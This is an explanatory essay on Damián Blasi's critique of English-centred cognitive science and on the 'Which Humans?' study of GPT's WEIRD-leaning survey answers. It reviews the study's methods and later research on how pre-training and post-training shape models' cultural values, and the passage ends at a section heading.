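# Damián Blasi, "Which Humans?" and the Western skew of language models

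## Damián Blasi and his case against treating English as typical

Damián Blasi is an Argentine linguist and cognitive scientist who uses the differences between the world's languages as evidence about the human mind. He is a research professor at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, funded by ICREA (a Catalan institution that supports senior researchers). In 2023 he published "Which Humans?" with Mohammad Atari, Mona Xue, Peter Park and Joseph Henrich. The paper found that GPT's answers to psychological questions are most similar to those of people in Western, rich, educated societies. Blasi had already criticized psychology researchers for mistaking English speakers for people in general, and "Which Humans?" extends that criticism to language models.

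Psychologists use WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic) to describe the societies that supply most participants in their studies. A language model is a computer system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, a first stage that developers call pre-training. In the later stages, called post-training, they use example answers, ratings and written rules to shape how the model responds to users. Alignment means making a model act on intended goals and values, which raises the question of whose goals and values those are.

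Blasi studied physics before turning to language. In a 2025 interview, the BJKS Podcast's *Damian Blasi*, he recalled starting a philosophy degree in Buenos Aires, running out of money within the year, and taking a full fellowship to study physics in Patagonia instead. According to his ICREA profile, *Damián Blasi*, he earned degrees from the Instituto Balseiro in 2009 and 2010, then a doctorate in Leipzig, formally in computer science, during which he also belonged to a linguistics department. He spent 2015 to 2019 in Zürich and then moved to Harvard, where he joined the group of Joseph Henrich, co-author of the 2010 paper that gave psychology the term WEIRD. He has held the Barcelona post since November 2023, and his curriculum vitae lists him as a member of UNESCO's expert committee for the World Atlas of Languages since 2022. Schmidt Sciences' profile *Damian Blasi* says he was selected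 as a Schmidt Science Polymath in 2025. *Language as a Living History*, published by FABBS, an American federation of behavioural and brain science societies, reports that he received the federation's Early Career Impact Award in 2026.

Blasi's background in physics left him worried about uneven data. On the podcast he called human history "a terrible experiment" because some conditions have been repeated many times and others hardly at all. A few language families have spread across continents, so they dominate any sample unless the researcher corrects for this.

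### The argument of 2022

In *Over-reliance on English hinders cognitive science* (2022), Blasi, Henrich and colleagues brought a version of that worry to psychology and neuroscience. They argue that cognitive scientists are mostly English speakers who study other English speakers, though English is one of roughly 7,000 languages and closely resembles only a handful of them. They also argue that the language people use affects how they perceive, remember, reason and deal with one another, as well as how they talk. A result from English speakers may therefore reflect English in particular, and researchers overgeneralise when they report it as a fact about the human mind.

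Blasi's case depends mostly on the claim that the language people speak affects the rest of their cognition. If it didn't, a psychologist of memory could safely ignore which language her participants spoke.

English is unusual in some respects and ordinary in others. Its spelling matches letters to sounds so irregularly that specialists have called it an outlier, and fewer than a third of languages allow three or more consonants before a vowel, as in "street". But when the podcast's host asked about directness in conversation, Blasi said he didn't think English was at either extreme. The argument doesn't require English to be the most unusual language, because any single language would be a bad sample, and English is the one psychologists happened to use. Blasi and colleagues also complain that psychologists apply a double standard, requiring people who study other languages to name the language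 in their titles while letting people who study English write as if about everyone. As a stopgap, they propose making people who study English add "in English".

The paper reviews dozens of findings. Three of them, traced back to the evidence, give a fair idea of how strong the case is.

Asifa Majid, one of the paper's five authors, had led a study in 20 languages that tested a widely held assumption about the senses. Researchers assumed that biology ranks them, with sight first, then hearing, touch, taste and smell, and that language reflects this ranking. The study measured codability, meaning how far speakers agree on a name for what they see, hear or smell. If biology fixed the ranking, agreement should fall off in roughly the same order everywhere. The 20 languages produced 13 different orders, and only English fitted the predicted one better than chance. This is a clear case against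 treating English as typical, because a researcher who tested only English speakers would have confirmed the theory. The study measured vocabulary, so it doesn't show whether people with few agreed words for smells also experience smells differently. The authors rely on other studies for that question.

Psychologists have long found that people recall the last items of a list especially well, and their models treat this recency effect as universal. Blasi and colleagues report that English speakers show it while speakers of languages like Japanese show the reverse, and they explain the difference by grammar. Each phrase has a head, the word that determines what kind of phrase it is. English tends to put the head early ("the man who was sitting at the bus stop"), so a listener can start interpreting the sentence at once. Japanese puts it late (roughly "who was sitting at the bus stop, the man"),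 so the listener has to remember the opening words until the head arrives. A lifetime of doing this might train people to remember the beginning of a list better.

The data come from Amici, Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues (2019), in *The word order of languages predicts native speakers' working memory*. They tested 24 to 30 adults in each of eight languages, four with early heads (Italian, Khmer, Northern Thai and Oshiwambo) and four with late ones (Japanese, Korean, Khoekhoe and Sidaama). Participants saw lists of pictures, numbers or grid positions and repeated them in order. Three of the six tasks tested short-term storage. The other three tested working memory by adding a distraction between items, such as checking a small sum. In the working memory tasks, speakers of late-head languages did better than the others on the first half of a list and worse on the second half (p = 0.01). In the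 storage tasks the two groups did not differ (p = 0.78), as the researchers had predicted. Sidaama speakers did not fit the pattern, perhaps because they had little experience with computers and took much longer over each trial.

Amici and colleagues tested no English speakers, so the 2022 paper's statement about English is an extrapolation from Italian, Khmer, Thai and Oshiwambo. The extrapolation is reasonable, since English meets three of their four criteria for an early-head language, but it is a little awkward in a paper that warns against assuming one population will behave like another. The study also compared only four languages with four others, and one of them was an exception, which is thin evidence for a general law of memory.

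How often people express thanks also varies between language communities. For *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude*, Floyd, Rossi and colleagues (2018) filmed in homes and villages across eight language communities and identified 928 granted requests. They counted any sign of appreciation as thanks, including a nod or a "sweet". English speakers expressed thanks after 18 of 124 granted requests, or 14.5%. Speakers of Cha'palaa, a language of Ecuador with no conventional phrase for "thank you", did so after none of 96. They still helped each other, as people did in every community studied.

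Blasi and colleagues use this against psychologists who treat spoken gratitude as essential to social bonds, and they stress that English speakers were almost four times as likely to give thanks as speakers of the other languages. Floyd and colleagues instead stress that thanks followed only 5.5% of granted requests overall, that Italians thanked about as often as the English, and that even the English gave no thanks for six favours in seven. The psychologists seem to have generalised from what English speakers believe about manners, and recordings of British people at home would have been enough to correct them.

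Cha'palaa speakers differ from Londoners in much besides grammar, and the 2022 paper acknowledges in a separate box that the field has not settled whether such differences are effects of language. English is dominant or official in more than 75 countries and territories with different histories, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of culture, because local varieties of English also differ in sound, vocabulary and grammar. Blasi and his co-authors allow that language and culture may be inseparable for most practical purposes. They are also wary of studies that link grammar to economics, such as the finding that people save more if their language has no obligatory future tense, because languages descend from common ancestors and religions and institutions spread along with them.

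Blasi sounded bolder on the podcast, where he said that language causally influences many kinds of thinking. But when the host mentioned Amazonian peoples who have no exact words for larger numbers, Blasi suggested that a lack of trade or storage might explain why they don't have those words.

Uncertainty about whether language or culture is responsible hardly affects the complaint about sampling, because a sample of English speakers is skewed either way. It matters much more for correcting the skew. If culture is responsible, recruiting people or collecting text in more languages will help only to the extent that it also brings in people who live differently.

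### Next-word prediction and English grammar

One passage of the 2022 paper discusses language models. Many influential models built on English are trained to predict the next word, so after "The girl went to the park to fly a" they should give a high probability to "kite". Researchers then noticed that models that do this well are also better at predicting human behaviour, such as how long readers spend on each word. They also found that the models whose internal representations most resemble brain activity are the best at predicting the next word. These results may seem to show that people and models process language in a similar way, and that next-word prediction captures something basic about the mind.

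Blasi and colleagues resist the conclusion because languages differ in how they use word order. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words, and in English only their order shows who did the chasing, so the words so far greatly narrow what can come next. Korean and Hungarian mark the roles on the nouns, while Guarani and Zulu mark them on the verb. Speakers of such languages can move words around for other purposes, and a listener may do better to attend to the markings than to predict the next word. If so, English speakers, especially literate ones, may predict more than much of humanity does. As support, Blasi and colleagues cite evidence that language models perform worse on languages of this type and that, outside English, a model that predicts better may not match human reading data any better.

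When a model trained on English resembles the minds of English readers, the cause could be something all minds share or English itself, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that the model is like humans in general. The authors conclude that next-word prediction may not be "an adequate language-independent foundation for synthetic models of human cognition". They hedge nearly every step and leave open that models with a different training task could do better. Their objection concerns only pre-training and has no direct bearing on the ratings and written rules of post-training.

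*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) shows that English has far more models and data than any other language. If a Hungarian model does worse than an English one, the cause could be Hungarian's freer word order, or simply that the model had less text and less attention from engineers. Separating these explanations would require training models on matched amounts of text in languages with rigid and with free word order. Occhini and colleagues counted models rather than testing them, so their work neither supports nor undermines the word-order argument, which remains a plausible hypothesis.

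### How well technology serves each language

Blasi has also asked a plainer question: how much good does language technology do for speakers of each language? Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, which appeared in the proceedings of the field's main conference, ACL, in 2022, built a measure for this. For each task and each language $l$ they computed a utility $u_l$, the performance of the technology divided by the best performance possible (or, failing that, the best anyone had achieved). They then weighted each language by a demand,

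$$d_l = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{l'} n_{l'}^{\tau}}$$

where $n_l$ is the number of speakers, and added up the products to get a global score, $M_\tau = \sum_l d_l u_l$, between 0 and 1.

The exponent $\tau$ encodes a moral choice between counting every speaker equally ($\tau = 1$) and counting every language equally ($\tau = 0$). If the world had two languages, one with 99 speakers and perfect technology and the other with a single speaker and none, the score would be 0.99 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.5 at $\tau = 0$. Counting speakers equally favours further work on Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which technology already serves fairly well. Counting languages equally favours work on small ones such as Warlpiri in Australia, and a compromise between the two settings favours large neglected languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba.

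Most tasks scored far better when languages were weighted by their number of speakers than when every language counted equally. Published speech synthesis covered more than 630 languages, about a tenth of the world's, but for the vast majority of them the quality was about half that of English. The standard tests of question answering covered 17 languages, and those of natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) covered 15.

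To find out why, Blasi and colleagues searched more than 60,000 conference papers for the names of languages. The approximate GDP of a language's users predicted the number of papers on it with substantially less error than the number of users did, although GDP and number of users are closely correlated. They also found that papers covering more languages earned no more citations, which gives researchers little career incentive to cover more of them. They acknowledge that conference papers are an imperfect guide to technology, because companies keep some systems private and researchers also publish in local conferences, such as the one held by Japan's language-processing society in 2020, which had 396 papers.

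These performance figures describe systems from before the chatbot boom. Occhini and colleagues later counted the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share them, using snapshots from each December between 2020 and 2025. English gained as many as 50,000 new models in a year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four. On the Gini scale, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one language has everything, inequality was 0.91, or 0.97 when the researchers excluded multilingual systems. They conclude that the gap is widening.

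Speaker numbers explained only about 30% of the variation among languages that had any models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Wealth and infrastructure helped to predict the number of models even after allowing for existing AI resources, which fits the earlier result about GDP. More surprisingly, the existence of a Bible translation did too. Such a translation gives developers a ready supply of text. The researchers identify 597 languages, mostly African and Asian, that have what is needed to develop language technology but fewer than three models each.

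The number of models measures effort, as Occhini and colleagues themselves say. One large multilingual system might do more for Igbo speakers than many small Breton models do for Breton speakers, and another English model adds very little for anyone. The widening gap in the number of models therefore doesn't establish that users' experience is becoming more unequal.

### Behemoth languages

In his 2024 talk *The Behemoth Language Bias*, Blasi argued that people outside linguistics should pay for research on language diversity. He first asked who benefits under each of the usual reasons. By his figures, satisfying curiosity about languages and improving psychology mainly serve people in affluent societies, who make up under 16% of the world, while rescuing endangered languages serves fewer than 20%. His own reason was that engineers, doctors, teachers and lawyers use English and a few other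 "behemoth languages" as the model for language in general, so their tools work measurably worse for everyone else. He estimated that this affects over 60% of people, many of whom speak thriving languages with hundreds of millions of users. The slides show no calculation for that figure, so it is best treated as a rough estimate.

Blasi's main example is the effort to detect Alzheimer's disease early and cheaply from the way people speak. English-speaking patients use more pronouns than healthy speakers. Where a healthy person describes a picture with "the dog is chasing a cat", a patient may say "he is chasing it". Bengali-speaking patients use *fewer* pronouns than healthy speakers, so a screening tool that looked for frequent pronouns would tend to pass them as healthy. One explanation for the English pattern is that patients lose track of what the listener knows, but that would lead patients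 to use more pronouns in any language. Blasi suggested that patients everywhere use whatever words are easy, and that Bengali pronouns are difficult because they vary with politeness, among other things.

When a tool like that gives a wrong answer, a doctor can eventually show that it was wrong, and a bad translation can be caught in the same way. But no answer key exists for values, such as how much a person should trust strangers or obey their parents. A researcher can only test which population's answers a model's replies resemble, as "Which Humans?" did. A model could write flawless Bengali and still answer such questions like a typical American, and training it on more Bengali text might improve its grammar without changing those answers.

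## How "Which Humans?" compared GPT with people in 65 countries

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues compared GPT's answers with those that people in many countries gave to the same questions in the World Values Survey (WVS). This long-running survey covers topics including religion, family, politics, trust, migration and corruption. One question asks people to choose between political priorities such as maintaining order, fighting rising prices and protecting freedom of speech. Interviewers mostly visit people at home, and each national sample represents all adults in private households, a much broader group than most psychology experiments cover.

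"Which Humans?" used the survey's seventh wave, which ran from mid-2017 to early 2022. After cleaning, the data covered 94,278 people from 65 nations, or about 1,450 per nation. The researchers sent the questions to GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, and collected 1,000 answers to each. After further cleaning, 262 variables remained. The main text doesn't mention telling GPT to answer as a person of any particular nationality, so these seem to be its default answers.

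The main text of the manuscript on Harvard's website doesn't give GPT's version, its settings or the language of the questions, any of which could change the results. It repeatedly refers to a Methods section that the manuscript doesn't contain. Atari and colleagues posted the paper on PsyArXiv, a site for psychology manuscripts, in September 2023. The *Working Papers* page for Henrich's group at Harvard still lists it, and no journal version seems to have followed. The numbers below therefore describe some version of GPT from 2023 or earlier, several generations behind the models people use now.

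"Which Humans?" used 1,000 GPT answers per question to capture variance with a sample about the size of a national one. These answers are closer to one person answering the same question 1,000 times than to 1,000 people each answering once, and how much they vary depends partly on a setting that controls the randomness of the output. Repeating the question is a good way to get a stable average, which is all the paper's main test needs, but it can't show whether GPT reflects the range of opinion inside a country.

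### Nearest to Americans, but still an outlier

"Which Humans?" put all the variables on a common scale and ran a hierarchical cluster analysis, which groups populations by how similar their answers are overall. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away. The paper repeated the comparison on six separate sets of questions, including happiness, trust and economic values, and found similar patterns, with GPT especially close to WEIRD populations on political attitudes.

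Uruguay's closeness to GPT is slightly awkward for a paper about WEIRD bias, because Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated 28 psychology studies around the world, had classed Uruguay as non-WEIRD and Chile as WEIRD. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), including Henrich, criticised this kind of sorting in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*. They point out that Henrich and his colleagues coined WEIRD as a rhetorical device to remind psychologists of human diversity, not as a scale. For measurement, they prefer a continuous number such as cultural distance from the United States, which "Which Humans?" uses in its main test.

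"Which Humans?" checked the clustering with a principal components analysis, which condenses hundreds of questions into a smaller number of dimensions, starting with the one along which the answers vary most. The first two dimensions, which together covered 34.3% of the variation, showed much the same pattern as the clustering. On the third and fourth, GPT was an outlier from the human populations.

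These findings are compatible, because the group closest to GPT can still be far from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Americans and Ethiopians are 6 units apart on the first dimension and have the same score on the third. GPT matches the Americans on the first dimension but is 6 units from both groups on the third. GPT is then closer to the Americans (6 units) than to the Ethiopians ($\sqrt{6^2 + 6^2} \approx 8.5$ units), but it is as far from the Americans as the Ethiopians are.

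GPT's answers differed from those of every population, though they were closer to Americans' answers than to Ethiopians'. Atari and colleagues report both findings, and "GPT answers like an American" is too strong a summary of their paper. Unfortunately, they leave the details of the third and fourth dimensions to a supplement, so a reader of the main text can't tell whether GPT's answers reflected unusual values or just an unusual way of filling in surveys.

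### Similarity and cultural distance

The main test in "Which Humans?" has two steps. The paper first correlated GPT's answers with each country's average answers across all the variables. This gave each country a similarity score, where 1 would mean that GPT's answers rise and fall from question to question exactly as the country's do, and 0 would mean no relation. The paper then correlated these scores with each country's cultural distance from the United States, to see whether GPT resembles people less the further their culture is from American culture.

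Cultural distance is a measure from Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, who again include Henrich. They borrowed it from population genetics, where a number called the fixation index expresses how far two populations have separated. They treated survey questions as locations in the genome and answers as the gene variants found there. In its simplest form the index is

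$$F_{ST} = \frac{H_T - H_g}{H_T}$$

where $H_T$ is how often two people differ in their answers when a researcher picks them from both countries combined, and $H_g$ is how often they differ when both come from the same country. If 70% of Americans and 30% of people in some other country say yes to a question, two people from the same country differ 42% of the time and two people from the combined population 50% of the time, so the distance on that question is $(0.50 - 0.42)/0.50 = 0.16$. Averaging over all the questions gives the distance between the countries. It is 0 when both countries have the same spread of answers, and 1 when everyone in one country gives one answer and everyone in the other gives another.

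Real distances are near the low end of the scale. In *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence*, a study of students on an American MBA programme, the students' home countries were between 0.025 and 0.192 from the United States. The index is the share of variation in answers that lies between countries, so even at 0.192 about four-fifths of the variation is among people in the same country. A model that matches a country's average could still be far from many of its people.

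An invented example with four questions and three countries shows how the two steps of the main test work together. Answers range from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Similarity to GPT | Distance from US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | | |
| Country A | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Country B | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
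| Country C | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.15 |

Each row of answers averages zero, which simplifies the arithmetic. The similarity for country A is the sum of the products of its answers and GPT's, divided by the square root of the product of the two rows' sums of squares: $(4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/\sqrt{10 \times 8} \approx 0.89$. The same calculation gives 0.32 for B and 0 for C. The second step compares the last two columns, similarity and distance. Similarity falls as distance rises, with a correlation of about −0.99.

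With the real data, the correlation was −0.70 (p < 0.001) across the 49 of the 65 nations for which a cultural distance was available. Cultural distance from the United States therefore accounts for about half of the variation in how well GPT matched each of these nations.

"Which Humans?" then checks whether the result depends on the choice of statistics. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the nations, was −0.72. That is reassuring because, as Muthukrishna and colleagues warn, the distance scale isn't linear, so a value of 0.6 is not twice as far as 0.3. Neighbouring countries also tend to resemble each other, so 49 nations provide less evidence than 49 unrelated cases would. The relationship remained strong when the analysis allowed for geography (B = −0.90, standard error 0.16).

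The similarity score doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. In the invented example, a country that answered (1, 0.5, −0.5, −1) would get a perfect 1, even though its people feel half as strongly as GPT about everything. This is another reason GPT can correlate well with a population and still be an outlier.

Averages also hide disagreement. If GPT always chose the middle of a scale, it would match the average of a country split evenly between the extremes. Muthukrishna and colleagues designed cultural distance partly to avoid this problem. They mention that Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 for individualism on a popular index of national cultures, although Brazilians vary more in their beliefs and values. "Which Humans?" compares cultural distance, which accounts for the spread of answers, with a similarity score that doesn't.

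### How much of the correlation was to be expected

Muthukrishna and colleagues also calculated cultural distance from the World Values Survey. They used the 2005–2009 and 2010–2014 waves, with 170,247 people in 80 countries, and kept the questions about values, beliefs and behaviour that people could plausibly learn from one another. "Which Humans?" used the next wave, with different respondents. But the survey repeats many of its questions, and a country's values don't usually change completely within a decade.

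Both variables in the main correlation therefore draw on much the same information. The cluster analysis had already shown that GPT's answers were closer to Americans' than to most other people's. If Ethiopians answer the survey very differently from Americans, they will probably answer it differently from GPT too. The correlation of −0.70 is largely the same finding expressed as a single number.

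That doesn't make the test circular, since it could have failed. If GPT had answered like people in Pakistan, similarity would have increased with distance from the United States, and if it had resembled nobody in particular, there might have been no correlation. But the paper needs a benchmark. "Which Humans?" could have run the same test with Canada's answers in place of GPT's. Canada would presumably also produce a strong negative correlation, and comparing the two would show how closely GPT follows the pattern of a real Western country. The paper could also have measured distance from other countries. Muthukrishna and colleagues offer a scale centred on China and a tool for making others. If similarity fell more steeply with distance from the Netherlands, say, then "American" would be the wrong description of GPT's answers.

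### Wealth as a rival explanation

The last check in "Which Humans?" avoids the overlap by using figures from outside the survey. A country's similarity to GPT had a correlation of 0.85 with the UN's Human Development Index (which combines income, education and life expectancy), 0.85 with GDP per person on a logarithmic scale, and 0.69 with the percentage of people who use the internet.

"Which Humans?" presents these correlations as support for the WEIRD interpretation, which predicts that GPT will resemble people in developed, rich and connected countries. All three are positive, as predicted, but two are stronger than the correlation with cultural distance that they are meant to support. GDP per person accounts for about 72% of the variation in similarity to GPT, and cultural distance for 49%. The comparison is rough because the three checks may cover more nations than the 49 in the main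 test. Still, a country's wealth apparently predicts its resemblance to GPT at least as well as its cultural closeness to the United States does.

Rich countries are also more likely to be Western, educated and democratic, so simple correlations can't separate wealth from these other traits. *Which Humans?* reports no analysis that includes both wealth and cultural distance. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues later compared the five parts of WEIRD in one analysis of a GPT-3.5 model in *Whose Values Prevail?* (2025). National income was the strongest predictor, ahead of being Western.

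The results of "Which Humans?" are compatible with a bias toward Western countries, rich countries, or some of both. If being Western mattered most, GPT should match people in poor Western countries better than people in rich Asian ones. If wealth mattered most, GPT would represent the world's poor worst, whatever their culture, and comparing Americans with Japanese would largely miss the problem.

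### Hair, beards and shampoo

Besides survey questions about opinions, "Which Humans?" used a test of thinking style, the triad task, to see whether GPT handles other psychological tasks in a WEIRD way. In this task, a person sees three things and picks the two that belong together. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", someone who pairs hair with beard is grouping by category, which psychologists call analytic thinking. Someone who pairs hair with shampoo is grouping by how things go together in life, which they call holistic thinking. Earlier research had found that people in WEIRD societies favour categories more than people elsewhere do.

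Atari and colleagues gave GPT 20 triads and asked "which two of the three are most closely related". They ran the whole set 1,100 times because GPT sometimes failed to give a valid answer in early trials. They gathered results from 31 human populations for comparison. GPT's average was closest to the averages for people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

The −0.70 correlation comes from the survey answers, although the abstract links it to GPT's performance on "cognitive psychological tasks". For the triad task, "Which Humans?" reports GPT's place among the 31 populations but does not report a correlation with cultural distance, so the evidence about thinking style is weaker than the abstract suggests.

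The human samples are weaker here too. All the participants took the test on the website yourmorals.org, except the Mapuche, an indigenous people of Chile and Argentina, whom researchers interviewed individually with a similar version of the task. People who use a psychology website are unlikely to represent their countries. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues make a similar complaint about Many Labs 2, whose participants came from universities and an online work platform, because such people tend to be better educated and more comfortable with computers, and so more WEIRD, than their compatriots. In the triad data, this bias would probably shrink the differences between countries, making it harder to say which of them GPT resembles most.

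The result may also depend on the version of GPT or of the task. *The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models* (2023) reports the opposite result on a triad task, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both answered more holistically than the average person in most Chinese provinces.

### The average person

The last task concerns how people see themselves. Psychologists ask participants to complete ten or twenty sentences beginning "I am". People in WEIRD societies tend to mention personal traits ("I am hard-working"), while people elsewhere more often mention family ties and social roles ("I am a mother").

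"Which Humans?" adapted this task to find out how GPT perceives the average human. It asked GPT 1,100 times to "List 10 specific ways that an average person may choose to identify themselves", again starting with "I am". As expected, GPT described the average person by personal characteristics. The paper then compared how often GPT mentioned relationships with how often people in various populations do, and concluded that GPT sees the average human as WEIRD, although most humans aren't.

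This is the weakest comparison in the paper. The human participants described themselves, while GPT described someone else, and people may answer those two questions differently. A woman in Nairobi might call herself a mother and a daughter, yet describe an average person as friendly or hard-working, because she doesn't know that person's family. The wording may also have mattered, since asking how someone may "choose" to identify themselves could favour hobbies and traits over family ties, which people mostly don't choose.

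A fairer test would give people in each country the same question GPT received. If Kenyans also described the average person mainly by personal traits, GPT's answer would not be distinctively WEIRD.

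## How the skew gets into a model, and whose values alignment serves

Programmers say "garbage in, garbage out" when bad data leads to bad results. Atari and colleagues propose "WEIRD in, WEIRD out" to explain why GPT resembles people in rich Western countries. People elsewhere are less likely to be literate or to use the internet, and AI companies find their writing harder to collect. Most online text therefore comes from WEIRD people, mainly in English, and a model trained on it would reflect their psychology.

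This is plausible, but "Which Humans?" didn't test it. The researchers questioned a finished model that had gone through pre-training and post-training, so their results can't show which stage produced the skew. They call the training data the "most likely" cause in one place and only a possible cause in another. Later researchers have compared models before and after post-training, which gives better evidence.

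### Who writes the text

For *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) had a language model label 5.6 million items from public datasets by whether each contained cultural content and which place it was about. Among English web pages with cultural content and an identifiable place, 18% were about the United States, 8% about India and 4% about the United Kingdom. Spanish-language pages were about Spain more than twice as often as they were about Mexico, although Mexico has well over twice as many people. The labels record a page's subject rather than its author, so a British travel blog about Kerala would count as Indian.

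When Sahu and colleagues added languages to a dataset one at a time, the text covered more places, but the share with cultural content stopped rising. This fits Atari and colleagues' warning that larger models won't necessarily be less WEIRD, because the same people write most of the extra text. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions*, from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes a test of eight models on the similarities and differences among 170 countries in areas such as food, religion and holidays. Bigger models weren't reliably better, though the test measured knowledge rather than values.

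Collecting text from more countries may also reduce the Western skew less than one would hope if more educated people write most of it. White and Muthukrishna (2026), in *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries*, compared the World Values Survey answers of more and less educated people, using data from 268,992 people in 95 countries. More educated people were culturally closer to WEIRD countries, but no closer to China, Russia or India. According to LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026), they were significantly closer to the United States in 70% of the countries. For example, Russians with degrees were much closer to Americans than less educated Russians were.

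The abstract doesn't mention language models, so applying it to them is an inference. People who write a lot online are probably better educated than their neighbours, so a model that learned about Kenya from Kenyan websites would portray Kenyans as somewhat more Western than they are. This could explain part of the skew, even in a model whose text came evenly from every country. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since White stresses that educated people around the world remain diverse, and the survey can't be used to estimate how much it explains.

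The strong link between national income and similarity to GPT may partly reflect schooling rather than wealth. White and Muthukrishna found that more educated people were closer to WEIRD values, but higher-income people did not show the same pattern.

Training text may not fully explain whose values a model's answers reflect. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that AceGPT did not move toward Arab values after its developers post-trained it on Arabic text. Three Chinese models trained heavily on Chinese text also stayed on the self-expression side of the cultural map, as Western models do. The paper attributes these results to the survey method, which relied on ten questions in English. AceGPT's developers added the Arabic text late, so its result is better evidence about adding a culture's text after pre-training than about pre-training itself.

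### Who supplies the example answers and ratings

Post-training usually has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, people or other models compare answers, and developers train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. Developers choose who writes the examples and who judges the answers, which they can't do for text from the internet.

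The clearest evidence that these steps matter comes from Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*. They asked eight models 1,320 questions in each of 24 languages. The questions covered topics such as the values that shape family life, and the models were told to choose which place to answer about. Most models usually chose a country where the language of the question is official. Among the other answers, Japan was the most common choice for five of the eight models and the United States for two, with one tie.

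To find out where this preference came from, the researchers tested other models whose developers had released versions from different stages of training, using English only. Before post-training, the models' answers were spread fairly evenly across countries. Afterwards, they were concentrated on the United States and Japan. For one of these models, a version of OLMo, an evenness score (where 1 is perfectly even) fell from 0.84 to 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning and barely changed during preference tuning. The model named more countries after fine-tuning, 151 instead of 102, but it named most of them rarely.

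A model might choose Japan as an example because Japanese festivals and food are famous, without answering questions as a Japanese person would. So the experiment shows that post-training can narrow the range of cultures a model brings up, but not that post-training gave any model its values.

An earlier study, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), comes closer to measuring values. It gave nine versions of two model families 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had also answered. Alignment raised the models' agreement with Americans relative to their agreement with people in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but made no clear difference relative to people in Germany, Australia or Brazil, so "more American" would be too narrow a description of the change.

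Three of the four main chat models in that study learned from GPT-4's ratings. If GPT has a WEIRD skew, developers who use it to rate answers may pass the skew on to other companies' models. Ryan and colleagues also examined a reward model (a system that scores answers during training) and found that it rated 99.4% of other countries more negatively than the United States. The language model trained with it didn't seem to pick up this preference, however, so bias in the ratings doesn't always carry over to the model.

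Human judges aren't necessarily Western either. Ryan and colleagues mention that OpenAI aligned an early model using judgments from mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Paid raters generally follow a company's instructions, so a Filipino rater may be applying rules written in California.

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven models before and after post-training. They made them choose which country had acted more justifiably in invented disputes, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was close to neutral about China before post-training and favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. Six of the seven models shifted toward their developer's side, but that could easily happen by chance (p = 0.125), and only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China. The models may also have had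 preferences before post-training that the forced choice didn't reveal.

Taking sides in a dispute is different from holding a country's everyday values. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models with World Values Survey answers, and none most closely matched the population of the country it came from.

These studies suggest that pre-training isn't the only cause of the skew. Post-training seems to strengthen some preferences and create others. One possible reason is that post-training datasets contain less cultural content. Sahu and colleagues found such content in 65% of their pre-training sample, but in only 12% of a large set of example instructions, 18% of a preference dataset and under 1% of a reasoning dataset that was mostly mathematics. They labelled whole documents in the pre-training sample but only the prompts in the other datasets, which probably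 exaggerates the drop. Post-training may make a model lose some of the cultural knowledge it gained in pre-training, but the researchers didn't measure how much it forgets.

### Who writes the rules

Developers also decide what a model should refuse to say. Atari and colleagues point out that societies have different norms about what is harmful or offensive, so a company that trains a model to avoid offence has to adopt somebody's norms. They also say this training could make a model less like people in general, since people do say hateful and dangerous things. That might help explain why GPT, though closest to Americans, was an outlier relative to every human population.

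Rules can also affect the training text. According to *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek removed data that reflected specifically American views when it built DeepSeek-V2, and the model then did worse on alignment tests focused on the United States. DeepSeek apparently regarded American values in the data as contamination. An American company could easily leave the same text in without noticing it had made a choice.

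Anthropic writes down some of the values it wants Claude to have and trains the model partly on these principles, using a method called Constitutional AI. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for a bias toward individualism and found it in all three. The paper links Claude's score to principles that favour individual autonomy. But GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trained separately, had virtually the same score, and Gemini's was somewhat lower. Claude's principles may well encourage individualism, but a model can develop the same bias without them.

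### Four answers to "whose values?"

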